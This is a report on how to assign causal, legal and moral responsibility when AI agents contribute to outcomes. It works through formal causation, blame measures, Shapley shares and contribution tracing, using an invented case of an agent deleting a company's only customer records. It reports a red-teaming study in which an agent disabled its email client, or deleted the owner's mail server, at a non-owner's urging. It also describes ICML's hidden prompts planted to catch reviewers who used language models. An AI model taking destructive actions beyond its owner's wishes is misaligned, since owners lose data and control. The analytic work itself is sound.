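# Attributing responsibility when AI agents contribute to human actions

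## What does it mean to be responsible for what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, and it searches, writes files, runs code, sends messages or spends money until it finishes the task or gets stuck. When the result is a loss or an unusually good piece of work, people ask who is responsible. That question is much older than computers, but agents make it harder because the person who set the task often did not choose, or even see, the step that led to the result.

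The word "responsible" has several meanings. A person can cause a loss without being to blame for it, and can owe compensation for a loss that somebody else caused. Two people can argue about who is responsible for an agent's mistake when one means who caused it and the other means who should pay.

### What an agent consists of

There is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by Singapore's media and technology regulator for organisations deploying agents. For questions of responsibility, the most useful definition is probably the one in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026). It defines an agent as a system in which a language model picks the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, unlike an ordinary program, whose steps a programmer fixes beforehand.

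*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model inside an execution loop. The model receives the task and whatever it can observe of its surroundings, then produces a plan or a request, such as to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The loop then repeats, with checks on the results along the way. The step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and results is the agent's trace.

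Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes its parts. Tools let the agent inspect and edit files, search, run commands and run tests. They also limit what it can find out. For example, an agent that cannot check whether a backup exists cannot learn that there is none. Memory determines which instructions, observations and earlier results are still available when the model makes its next choice. Planning splits the task into intermediate goals. Sub-agents take over part of the work, though using them adds some coordination work. In one common arrangement, a supervising agent calls specialist agents much as it would call any other tool, so a person can instruct one agent and have another, which they have never addressed, carry out the instruction.

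Because the model selects each step at run time, two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths. When a step does damage, there may be no programmer who wrote it or manager who ordered it. An investigator then has to ask who made the step possible and who could have stopped it.

IMDA's distinction between an agent's action-space and its autonomy is part of the answer. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human has to approve a step. Different people often control the two, so someone may grant permissions without ever seeing the task, or set a task without knowing how broad the permissions are.

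### The parties

Almost every case involves a developer who built the model, a deployer who put it to work in a product or organisation, and a user who gave it the task. Third parties supply data or tools that the agent relies on. IMDA also distinguishes the companies that run agent platforms from those that build applications on them, and notes that one organisation can have several roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both the application's builder and its deployer.

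Other people can affect an agent without holding any of these roles. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, chat channels, file storage and the ability to run commands, then had twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks, with encouragement to try to break them. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. In one case somebody other than the owner got an agent to protect a secret held in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client altogether, without properly checking that the secret was gone. (Elsewhere in the paper the researchers describe the same episode as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server.)

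Shapira and colleagues then list who might be at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent unrestricted command access, and the company that trained the model. They do not pick one, and they point out that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would each be answering a different question.

### Five senses of responsibility

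In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

The first is causal responsibility, which means that A was a cause of O. A need not be the only cause or the most important one. Philosophers have proposed various formal tests for what counts as a cause. Storms, faulty sensors and AI systems can all be causally responsible.

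Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. A night nurse is responsible for a ward in this sense even on a night when nothing happens. Porter and colleagues add that a role is reasonable to give somebody if it is clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. It is unreasonable, for example, to expect the driver of an automated car to take over instantly, because people cannot do that.

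Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished. Porter and colleagues treat negligence as the branch of common law most relevant to AI. For a defendant to be liable in negligence, they must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the breach must have caused the harm, and the harm must be of a kind the duty was meant to prevent.

Moral responsibility, which makes someone a fitting target of praise or blame, has two levels here. An outcome is *attributable* to a person when it came from their voluntary and informed action, so it makes sense to ask for their reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. For example, a surgeon who takes a sensible risk and loses the patient can fairly be asked for reasons, and may have good ones.

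Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for that second level, where a person deserves resentment or a demand for an apology. Regulators and managers usually use "accountability" more broadly, to mean a duty to explain and justify what happened and to put it right. IMDA uses the word this way when it holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do, which does not imply that anyone is morally to blame. The rest of this report uses the broader meaning because it is more useful for AI agents.

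Even in ordinary cases, a person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion but is plausibly not to blame. Suppose the switch is in a factory, and a staff electrician wired it carelessly. The electrician is to blame. Even if the company hired, trained and supervised the electrician well, a court can make it pay, because under vicarious liability an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. A safety officer was responsible for inspecting the wiring, but is not to blame, because they inspected it properly the day before the electrician worked on it. A colleague who saw sparks and kept quiet out of spite is blameworthy, but a negligence claim against them fails if the law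 gave them no duty to speak. The plant manager, who started the job that morning and had no part in any of this, still owes the injured an explanation and has to see that the wiring gets fixed.

The separation isn't complete. Porter and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, so the spiteful colleague is to blame for the explosion only if speaking up would have helped. They make causation a condition of liability too. That fits negligence, but the blameless employer has to pay only because the law attributes the electrician's wrong to the company. Causing something, however, is not enough to make a person liable or blameworthy. People find this hard to keep in mind. Porter and colleagues mention guidance from NHS England, which runs the country's health service, advising investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word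 "cause" altogether because readers take it to imply blame.

In this scheme, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties or liability, because no legal system treats it as a person. Porter and colleagues also deny it moral responsibility, because they hold that it is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose not to act as it does. They adopt this as a premise and do not argue for it at length, though philosophers who start from the lack of consciousness or understanding mostly reach the same conclusion. Companies, however, can be liable and can be to blame, ultimately through the people who make them up. So investigators who stop at "the agent did it" have identified a cause but not anyone who is liable or to blame.

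### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.

Control means that the person could, in practice, have acted otherwise. Someone acting under threat lacks control, and so does someone whose job allowed only two seconds to prevent an accident that takes ten seconds to understand.

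The knowledge condition is harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses a running example in which John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he had not bothered to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think such ignorance excuses him only partly or not at all. Many therefore ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen, as well as what the person did foresee.

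How specific the foresight has to be is disputed. On a strict view, John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while on a looser one he need only have believed that somebody might get hurt. The difference matters a great deal for AI agents, because almost everyone who deploys one knows that it may do something harmful but can't predict what.

Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and others make a more radical argument. If John's ignorance counts against him only when he is to blame for it, he must have done something blameworthy earlier, such as throwing away the safety booklet unread. But to be to blame for that act, he must have known at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't, we have to look for a still earlier blameworthy act, and so on until we find one he knew was wrong. In many cases there is no such act, so they conclude that people deserve blame far less often than we think.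 Opponents reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy, even though the danger was not on the babysitter's mind. They add that if blame required conscious awareness, people could avoid it by not thinking about what they were doing. That reply supports blaming a company that never asked what its agent might delete.

### The deleted storage volume

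The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A manager tells an AI agent to cut the company's cloud bill, which is what it pays to rent computers and storage over the internet. The agent assigns part of the job to a sub-agent, which deletes a storage volume (roughly, a rented disk) that held the only copy of the company's customer records. The manager had approved "clean up unused storage", the deployer had granted deletion rights, and the developer had released the model without testing it for mistakes of this kind.

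The agent gave the job to the sub-agent, whose command destroyed the records. The manager's approval and the deployer's grant of rights were also causes if the deletion depended on them. The developer's role is less clear, because a test would have made no difference if it had missed the problem.

The people have little basis for claiming that they lacked control. The manager could have asked for a list of volumes before approving anything. The deployer could have withheld the deletion rights, or required a human to confirm each deletion, as IMDA recommends for irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data. The developer could have run the tests.

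Knowledge is harder to assess. The phrase the manager approved left out which volumes would be deleted and whether copies existed. Approval requests can include more information. IMDA describes a coding agent at the Chinese company Tencent that explains complex commands in plain language to the person approving them. For one database command, the explanation states what the command will do, where the result will go, and that the original data will not change. If the manager had seen a similar explanation and still approved the deletion, ignorance would be a much weaker excuse. The deployer and the developer knew less about this volume than the manager could have found out, but they were better placed to know that an agent with deletion rights will eventually delete the wrong thing.

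Computing has produced similar cases before. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom later died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The cloud-storage case has the same problem, and it also includes two participants that made choices but, on the usual view, cannot be blamed for them.

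If the records had survived and the bill had fallen by a third, the company might have wanted to know how much of the saving to credit to the manager and how much to the agent. The deletion raises the same question about a loss. But the customers whose records are gone want to know who should answer for the loss, and a complete list of what each contributed would not settle that for them.

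## How can shares of causal responsibility be calculated?

The simplest way to find out whether something caused a loss is to imagine the same events without it. If the loss would not have happened, that thing is a but-for cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where people sue for compensation. Suppose that in the cloud-storage case deletion commands take effect only after the manager approves the clean-up. Then the manager's approval passes the test, because without it the company would still have its customer records. The sub-agent's command also passes if nothing else would have deleted the volume.

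The but-for test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome, which is often the case. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. If you remove one, the other still burns the forest, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused the fire. AI systems can run into the same problem when two components do the same job. If an agent gave a clean-up task to two sub-agents, and both sent a command to delete the same storage volume, either command alone would have erased the records on it, so neither would pass the test.

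Shares of causal responsibility are harder to calculate when one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Intuitively, Suzy broke the bottle, but it would have broken without her.

### Writing the causes down as equations

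Repairing the test takes a more careful description of what depended on what. A structural causal model gives one, using variables linked by equations. For the version with two sub-agents, let M be 1 if the manager approves the clean-up and 0 otherwise. Let A and B be 1 if the first and second sub-agents send their deletion commands, and let D be 1 if the company loses the records. Then:

D = min(M, max(A, B))

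So the records are lost if the manager approves and at least one sub-agent sends the command. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. Changing M can change D, but changing D, for example through a fire that destroys the records, doesn't change M. To work out what would have happened without the first sub-agent's command, we set A to 0, leave the other equations alone and solve again. Setting a variable by hand like this is called an intervention, and the result is a counterfactual.

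A modeller also has to decide what to leave in the background. Halpern points out that a model of an ordinary forest fire would treat oxygen as background, while a model of a fire on Mount Everest might include it as a variable. Only variables whose values the model determines can be causes in it, so oxygen can be a cause in the second model but not the first. The equation above also treats the deployer's grant of deletion rights as background, so in that model the deployer can't be a cause of the loss, whatever the deployer did.

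Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl use these models to define an actual cause by three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome both happened. Second, the outcome would have depended on the candidate under some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables. Third, the candidate includes nothing unnecessary, so "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause of the fire.

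The second condition is the main test, but it would admit far too many causes if modellers could imagine any contingency. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, in the imagined contingency, the candidate still produces the outcome even if we reset variables on the path between the two to their actual values.

In the cloud-storage model, the manager's approval (M) counts as a cause of the loss (D) without any contingency, because D depends on M as things stand. The first sub-agent's command needs the contingency that the second sub-agent sent nothing. The loss then depends on the first command, so that command is a cause. By the same argument, the second command is also a cause.

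If the model records only who threw, Suzy's and Billy's throws come out as equal causes of the bottle breaking. A better model also records whether each rock hit the bottle while it was whole. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw would have made the difference, but only by hitting the whole bottle, which his rock never actually did. If we hold fixed that his rock never hit the whole bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw even if Billy throws, so his throw is not a cause. An agent's trace can supply the same kind of detail. If the first command deleted the volume and the second returned a "volume not found" error, only the first caused the loss.

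Halpern later changed the definition so that a contingency may only hold other variables at their actual values. The change affects cases with two sufficient causes, such as the example in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) of two snipers whose bullets hit the victim's heart at the same instant. Under the newer definition, the two shots together are the cause, and each shot is only part of that cause. The calculations below use the older definition, on which the degree of responsibility was based.

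### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, a factor either is a cause or isn't, so each vote for the winner is equally a cause in an 11–0 election and a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* therefore measures how close each factor came to being decisive. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor alone. If the factor isn't a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

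In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before any one voter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In the cloud-storage case with two sub-agents, the manager's degree is 1. Each sub-agent's degree is 1/2, because the other's command would have to be removed before its own became decisive.

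These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. They total 2 in the cloud-storage case and 6 in the 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, though each of the hundred could fairly point out that 99 others voted the same way. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, and another adds 100, both get the same degree of responsibility for the collapse.

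The measure is more useful to an engineer. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to test fault tolerance, because if no component has a high degree of responsibility for an outcome, no single failure will change that outcome. A degree of 1/2 for each sub-agent means the company could not have saved the records by fixing only one of them. The measure also has some psychological support. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), it was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how participants in a group game assigned responsibility.

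The degree of responsibility still depends on how much detail the model contains. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in the model that records only the throws, and 1 once the model includes which rock hit. (It goes back to 1/2 if the modeller refuses to consider a contingency in which Billy's perfectly aimed throw misses.) Likewise, adding the error message to the cloud-storage model raises the first sub-agent's degree from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0.

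A person's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by probability. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

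Now suppose the manager thought there was a 5% chance that the clean-up would include a volume with no copy. Approval would be decisive in that case and harmless otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.05. If the manager had read a list that marked this volume as the only copy, the degree of blame would be close to 1.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities are used. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Given the doctor's actual beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient, and given the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs and doesn't determine which to use.

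The answer also depends on whether we ask before or after the harm. In another of their examples, spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so the degree of blame is 1/3 and the corresponding damage is $100. The degree of blame is also 1/3 if an agent raises the risk of an accident from 2% to 3% and an accident happens, even though most such accidents would have happened anyway.

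### Dividing one loss among several contributors

Dividing a loss among contributors requires shares that add up to the whole loss. The usual tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. The calculation treats the contributors as arriving one at a time, with the loss happening as soon as enough of them are present. For each order of arrival, the contributor who completes the set is assigned the whole loss, and the others are assigned nothing. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of their assigned amounts over all possible orders.

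As a formula, contributor j's share is the sum, over every group S that includes j, of

(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the loss a group would cause by itself. In the cloud-storage case, v is 1 if the group is enough to cause the loss of the records and 0 if it isn't.

If the loss requires both the manager and one agent, they can be added in two orders. Whoever is added second completes the set needed for the loss, and each is second in one order, so each gets 1/2 of the responsibility.

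With two sub-agents, either of which would have sufficed, there are six possible orders. The manager comes first in two of them, and whichever sub-agent comes second completes the set, so each sub-agent completes it once. In the other four, at least one sub-agent comes before the manager, so the manager completes the set. The manager therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each sub-agent gets 1/6.

Finally, suppose the loss requires the manager, a planner that decides what to delete, and an executor that runs the command. The set is complete only when the last of the three is added. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the responsibility.

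| What the loss needed | Shapley shares | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The manager and one agent | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| The manager and either of two sub-agents | Manager 2/3, each sub-agent 1/6 | Manager 1, each sub-agent 1/2 |
| The manager, a planner and an executor | 1/3 each | 1 each |

The top and bottom rows could describe the same software. If we count it as one agent, the manager carries half of the loss. If we count it as a planner and an executor, the manager carries a third, and adding a checker that has to confirm each command reduces that to a quarter. In general, a manager who did and knew the same things carries 1/(n+1) of the loss if we split the AI into n parts that were all necessary, but n/(n+1) if the parts were interchangeable. With ten parts, these shares are 1/11 and 10/11.

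So the human's share depends on how we divide the AI into parts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to calculate a percentage from an architecture diagram. One remedy is to treat all the AI components as one contributor, which returns the manager's share to 1/2. Another is to divide up the human as well. If the manager's instruction and approval were both necessary, and we list them separately alongside the planner and the executor, each of the four gets 1/4 and the manager's total is again 1/2. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either remedy.

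People often defend the Shapley value as the only fair way to divide responsibility. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) lists three requirements for dividing blame. The shares must add up to the group's total. Renaming the contributors must not change anyone's share. And a contributor who adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another must get at least as large a share in the first. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. But his proof starts from a given list of contributors, so it doesn't settle whether a planner and an executor should count as one contributor or two.

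The requirement that shares add up is also open to doubt. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an argument by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much of it came from the carrots. Similarly, if a loss needed both the manager and the agent, removing either would have prevented all of it. Each gets a share of 1/2 because the method makes the shares add up to 1 and treats like contributors alike, not because anyone measured that each did half.

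Exact calculation also becomes impractical when there are many contributors, because it has to consider every possible group, and thirty contributors form more than a billion groups. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing degrees of responsibility is also intractable in the worst case. An investigator with a trace of several thousand steps will usually have to combine steps before calculating shares, which means deciding again what counts as one part.

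### Adding what people believed and what care would have cost

A manager's Shapley share is 1/2 whether they approved carelessly or had no way to foresee the loss. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) instead measures blame by comparing the action a person took with each alternative, and calculating how much more likely the action made the bad outcome, according to that person's beliefs. Blame is reduced if the better alternative would have required a large sacrifice, so someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying gets little or no blame for not doing so.

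The degree of blameworthiness relative to one alternative is

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where δ is the increase in probability, or 0 if there was none, and the extra cost counts as 0 if the alternative was cheaper. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it sets how much cost matters. A large N makes cost almost irrelevant. The overall degree is the highest one that any alternative gives.

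Suppose the manager believed that immediate approval carried a 5% risk of losing records and that asking for a list of volumes first would cut the risk to 1%. Then δ is 0.04. Suppose also that asking takes one more unit of effort than approving. The degree of blameworthiness is then 0.036 if N is 10 and 0.02 if N is 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

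Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deliberately base the formula only on what the manager believed beforehand, so the result would be the same if the records had survived. They treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility, and only causation always depends on what actually happened. They also let an evaluator replace a person's beliefs with the ones the person should have had, as for a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe.

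On their account, praise requires that the person intended the good outcome, and it normally depends on how the action compares with a default such as doing nothing. Effort adds to praise, but only up to the amount that the easiest equally effective action would have required. So if an agent could have cut the cloud bill just as well, a manager who spent a week doing it by hand would earn little or no extra praise for the week's work.

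This approach can assign almost no blame to each member of a group for harm they cause together. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a hundred fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each is nearly certain that at least ten others will overfish, so each correctly concludes that restraint would make no difference. All of them overfish, the fish die out, and everyone's blameworthiness is close to 0. A deployer who grants excessive permissions could use the same excuse if other people in the company would have granted them anyway.

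Friedenberg and Halpern respond by comparing the probability of the bad outcome with what it would have been if the group had made some feasible joint effort. They discount the difference by how hard that effort would have been to organise. The result is the whole group's degree of blameworthiness, which they divide among its members using the Shapley value. The group's blame is small if the fishermen share no language and can't coordinate, but large if they could easily have agreed on fines.

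They test this on a committee of seven that needs four yes votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. For a no voter whose cost of switching was 2,000 units, the individual degree of blameworthiness is about 0.073 and the group's is about 0.390. For another with essentially the same beliefs but a switching cost of 500, the group's degree is unchanged and the individual's rises to about 0.120. That seems right, since the second member could have switched more easily. But the calculation needs costs and probabilities for every way that every subgroup could have coordinated, and it allows each contributor only one action, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds in an afternoon.

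### Definitions made for AI systems

Beckers wants a definition of responsibility that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use in their own decisions. The definition has three conditions: the agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

Beckers bases the definition of causation on the legal scholar Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was enough to guarantee the outcome. Beckers traces causes of this kind along a path to the outcome and adds a counterfactual check that some alternative action would not have produced the outcome by the same path or part of it. The definition counts each of the two simultaneous snipers as a cause without having to treat them as parts of a joint cause.

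Beckers's definition also disagrees with Halpern's newer definition in cases that could easily arise among software agents. Suppose a planner writes a deletion script for an executor, the executor doesn't run it, and a fallback program deletes the volume because the script was not run. Under Halpern's newer definition, writing the script is part of a cause of the loss, because if the planner had not written it and the executor had tried to run it, the fallback would not have run and the volume would have survived. Under Beckers's definition, writing the unused script is not a cause of the loss (his own example is a gun that someone loads and nobody fires). Beckers is surely closer to common sense here, but an investigator could cite respectable literature in support of Halpern's definition.

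An agent meets the condition about belief if another action would have made the outcome less likely. Even when no action would have, the agent meets it if another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be the one who caused it. This second possibility covers firing squads, where a marksman who is certain that the others will shoot can't change the prisoner's chances but can avoid taking part in the killing.

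The order of the steps matters. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Because of the bomb's wiring, flipping the switch also lowers the chance that his own choice causes the explosion, from 0.6 to 0.4. Under an earlier definition by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, which considers only the chance of causing the outcome, he would not be responsible, but Beckers thinks he plainly is.

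Beckers then defines an agent's degree of responsibility as the increase in the outcome's probability plus α times any increase in the probability that the agent causes it. Suppose the second sub-agent in the cloud-storage case was certain that the first would delete the volume anyway. Sending its own command didn't change the probability of loss but raised its probability of being a cause from 0 to 1, so its degree of responsibility is α. Beckers doesn't specify a value for α. An evaluator who thinks contributing to a harm that would happen anyway is nearly as bad as making it happen will choose a high one.

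The definition needs the agent's own probabilities, which are hard to determine for a language model. Replaying the run many times would measure only how often the loss follows, and that frequency may not match anything the model represented. Beckers also assumes that the control condition holds, because any action that results from the correct operation of an AI's program counts as under its control. Porter and colleagues, who deny that AI systems are voluntary actors, would reject that assumption. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Beckers holds that an agent can be responsible for an outcome without deserving blame or praise for it.

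In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) focus more on what an AI should have taken into account than on what it believed. They object that Shapley values tend to assign blame to whoever contributes more to a task. Their framework covers systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. The baseline is a human who decides every case alone.

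The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for avoidable errors, which the human working alone would not have made. Responsibility for inevitable errors, which the human would also have made, depends on whether the AI flagged the case. If it did, the human who decided the case is responsible. If it didn't, the AI and the designer are responsible, even though a flag would not have prevented the error. Qi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a human might help.

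They tested the framework on 5,863 chest X-rays, using a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. They counted 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI had not flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had. The framework attributes 156 of these 158 errors to the AI and the designer, including the 83 that the simulated doctor would have made as well. More than half of the errors are therefore attributed to parties whose failure to flag made no difference to the result. This rule is defensible as a way to encourage AI systems to ask for help, but it assigns responsibility based on duties, so its results should not be treated as findings about causes.

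In their other case study, Qi and colleagues use a different baseline from the one in their definition of blameworthiness, which compares the AI system with an alternative such as human-only grading. They replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4 and measured agreement with the true grades at 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then subtracted this from 1 to get a degree of blameworthiness of 0.522. This compares the system with perfect grading, so two human graders who sometimes got the grade wrong would also have received some blame.

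Applying the framework to the cloud-storage case means checking whether the agent flagged the deletion. The agent asked for approval, but only in vague terms. Qi and colleagues treat a case as either flagged or not, so a vague request can shift as much responsibility to the human as an informative one. They also leave sequences of decisions to future research, and their baseline is hard to apply to work that no human would have done alone.

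### Do the numbers hide value judgements?

All these calculations depend on choices that someone makes before doing the arithmetic. The choice of variables determined whether the deployer could be a cause, and dividing the AI into parts lowered the manager's responsibility from 1/2 to 1/3. The evaluator also picks the weights N and α. A critic can therefore object that these choices determine the result, and that a figure like 1/3 is a moral opinion presented as a measurement.

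The choice of baseline can change the shares even more. In the version where the loss needed both the manager and one agent, each has a share of 1/2, assuming that "without the manager" means nobody approved the request. Suppose it means instead that a typical colleague had the manager's job and would also have approved the request. The loss would then have happened without this manager, so the manager's share is 0 and the agent's is 1. The shares are reversed if "without the manager" again means nobody approved, but the agent is compared with a typical contractor who would also have deleted the volume.

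Halpern accepts that the answers depend on the model and regards this as an advantage. In his framework, something is a cause only relative to a particular model, and there is not necessarily one right model. People who disagree about what caused an accident often disagree about how to describe it. Writing out the variables and equations shows them where they disagree, while people arguing informally make the same modeling choices without stating them.

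This reply works well when the disagreement is about facts. Engineers can test whether the second sub-agent's command would have worked without the first, and they can check a trace to see which arrived earlier. The reply is weaker when the disagreement is about how many contributors an AI system counts as, or whom to compare the manager with. No experiment can settle those questions, and the parties have a stake in the answers. The manager's lawyer will want the planner, the executor and the checker listed separately, while the vendor's lawyer will insist that the vendor sold one product.

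A sensible investigator would therefore repeat the calculation under every defensible model and trust only the results that hold in all of them. If "without the manager" means that nobody approved, the manager's Shapley share ranges from 1/4 to 2/3 across the versions above with at most three AI components, while the manager's degree of responsibility is always 1. The company can be confident that the loss depended on the approval, but it has no comparable basis for saying that the manager was one-third responsible.

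## How can human and AI contributions to shared work be told apart?

These calculations require knowing what each contributor did, which can be the hardest thing to find out when a person and an AI work together. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who develops an essay with an AI over twenty turns. The student types every word, but the AI proposes the central thesis and restructures the main paragraphs. Another student dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist. A teacher who sees only the essays can't distinguish these cases, and a teacher who judges by who typed the words will give more credit to the student who contributed less.

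Asking the students later may not help much, because people misremember whether they used AI to make something, according to *The AI Memory Gap* (2025). The three main alternatives are to look for signs of AI in the finished product, trace the process that led to it, and compare work done with AI to similar work done without it.

### Looking for AI in the finished product

Some detectors look for habits of style typical of language models. Others look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Other tools record authorship while people work. Kim and colleagues mention DraftMarks, which marks who wrote or edited each part of a text, and Agent Trace, a format for recording which code an AI generated.

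All of these tools try to identify who produced the words or the code. Even a perfect one would therefore flag an essay if the student made every decision but had an AI write the text. It would also clear an essay that a student wrote using a thesis the AI came up with.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes two rules that the machine learning conference ICML set for its paper reviewers. The strict rule banned the use of language models, while the other let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish their wording, but not to assess the paper critically. ICML then used hidden prompts to catch reviewers breaking the strict rule. These are instructions that a model will read and may follow, but that a human reader is unlikely to notice. ICML rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with reviews that appeared to break the rule.

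Detection suits a total ban on models, because any use violates the ban. But it does little to show which parts of a review the model supplied. A reviewer who asked a model to explain one difficult proof could get caught in the same way as one who never read the paper.

### Tracing how the goals took shape

Kim and colleagues built a system called CoTrace that analyses the conversation instead of the product. Language models do the analysis, in four stages.

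CoTrace first goes through the conversation in blocks of four turns and lists the actions in each message, such as requesting something, adding a constraint or providing code. It links each action to an outcome the two parties are working towards, such as "a full-day Manhattan itinerary". It also labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither.

Next, CoTrace splits each outcome into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "Include a rest stop after lunch." It records who created each requirement and whether anyone later changed or dropped it.

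The third stage scores each action's influence on a requirement. An action that creates or changes the requirement has direct influence and scores 4 or 5. An action that only supplies something that leads to the requirement, such as a clarifying question or a draft with an obvious gap, has indirect influence and scores 1 to 3.

Finally, CoTrace adds up the scores. For a speaker p, a role ρ (shaping or executing) and a requirement r, the contribution is

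M(p, ρ, r) = the sum of I(a → r) over every action a that p took in role ρ

where I(a → r) is the influence score of the action on the requirement. Adding the results for all the requirements gives each speaker's total.

Suppose the manager in the cloud-storage case asks an agent to cut the bill by a third and clean up unused storage. The agent replies that it will delete only volumes that nobody has opened for 90 days. The manager gets 5 points for creating the requirement about the bill. The agent gets 5 points for creating the 90-day requirement, and the manager might get 3 more because the request led to it. The manager then has 8 points for shaping the goal and the agent has 5, so the agent did 38% of the shaping.

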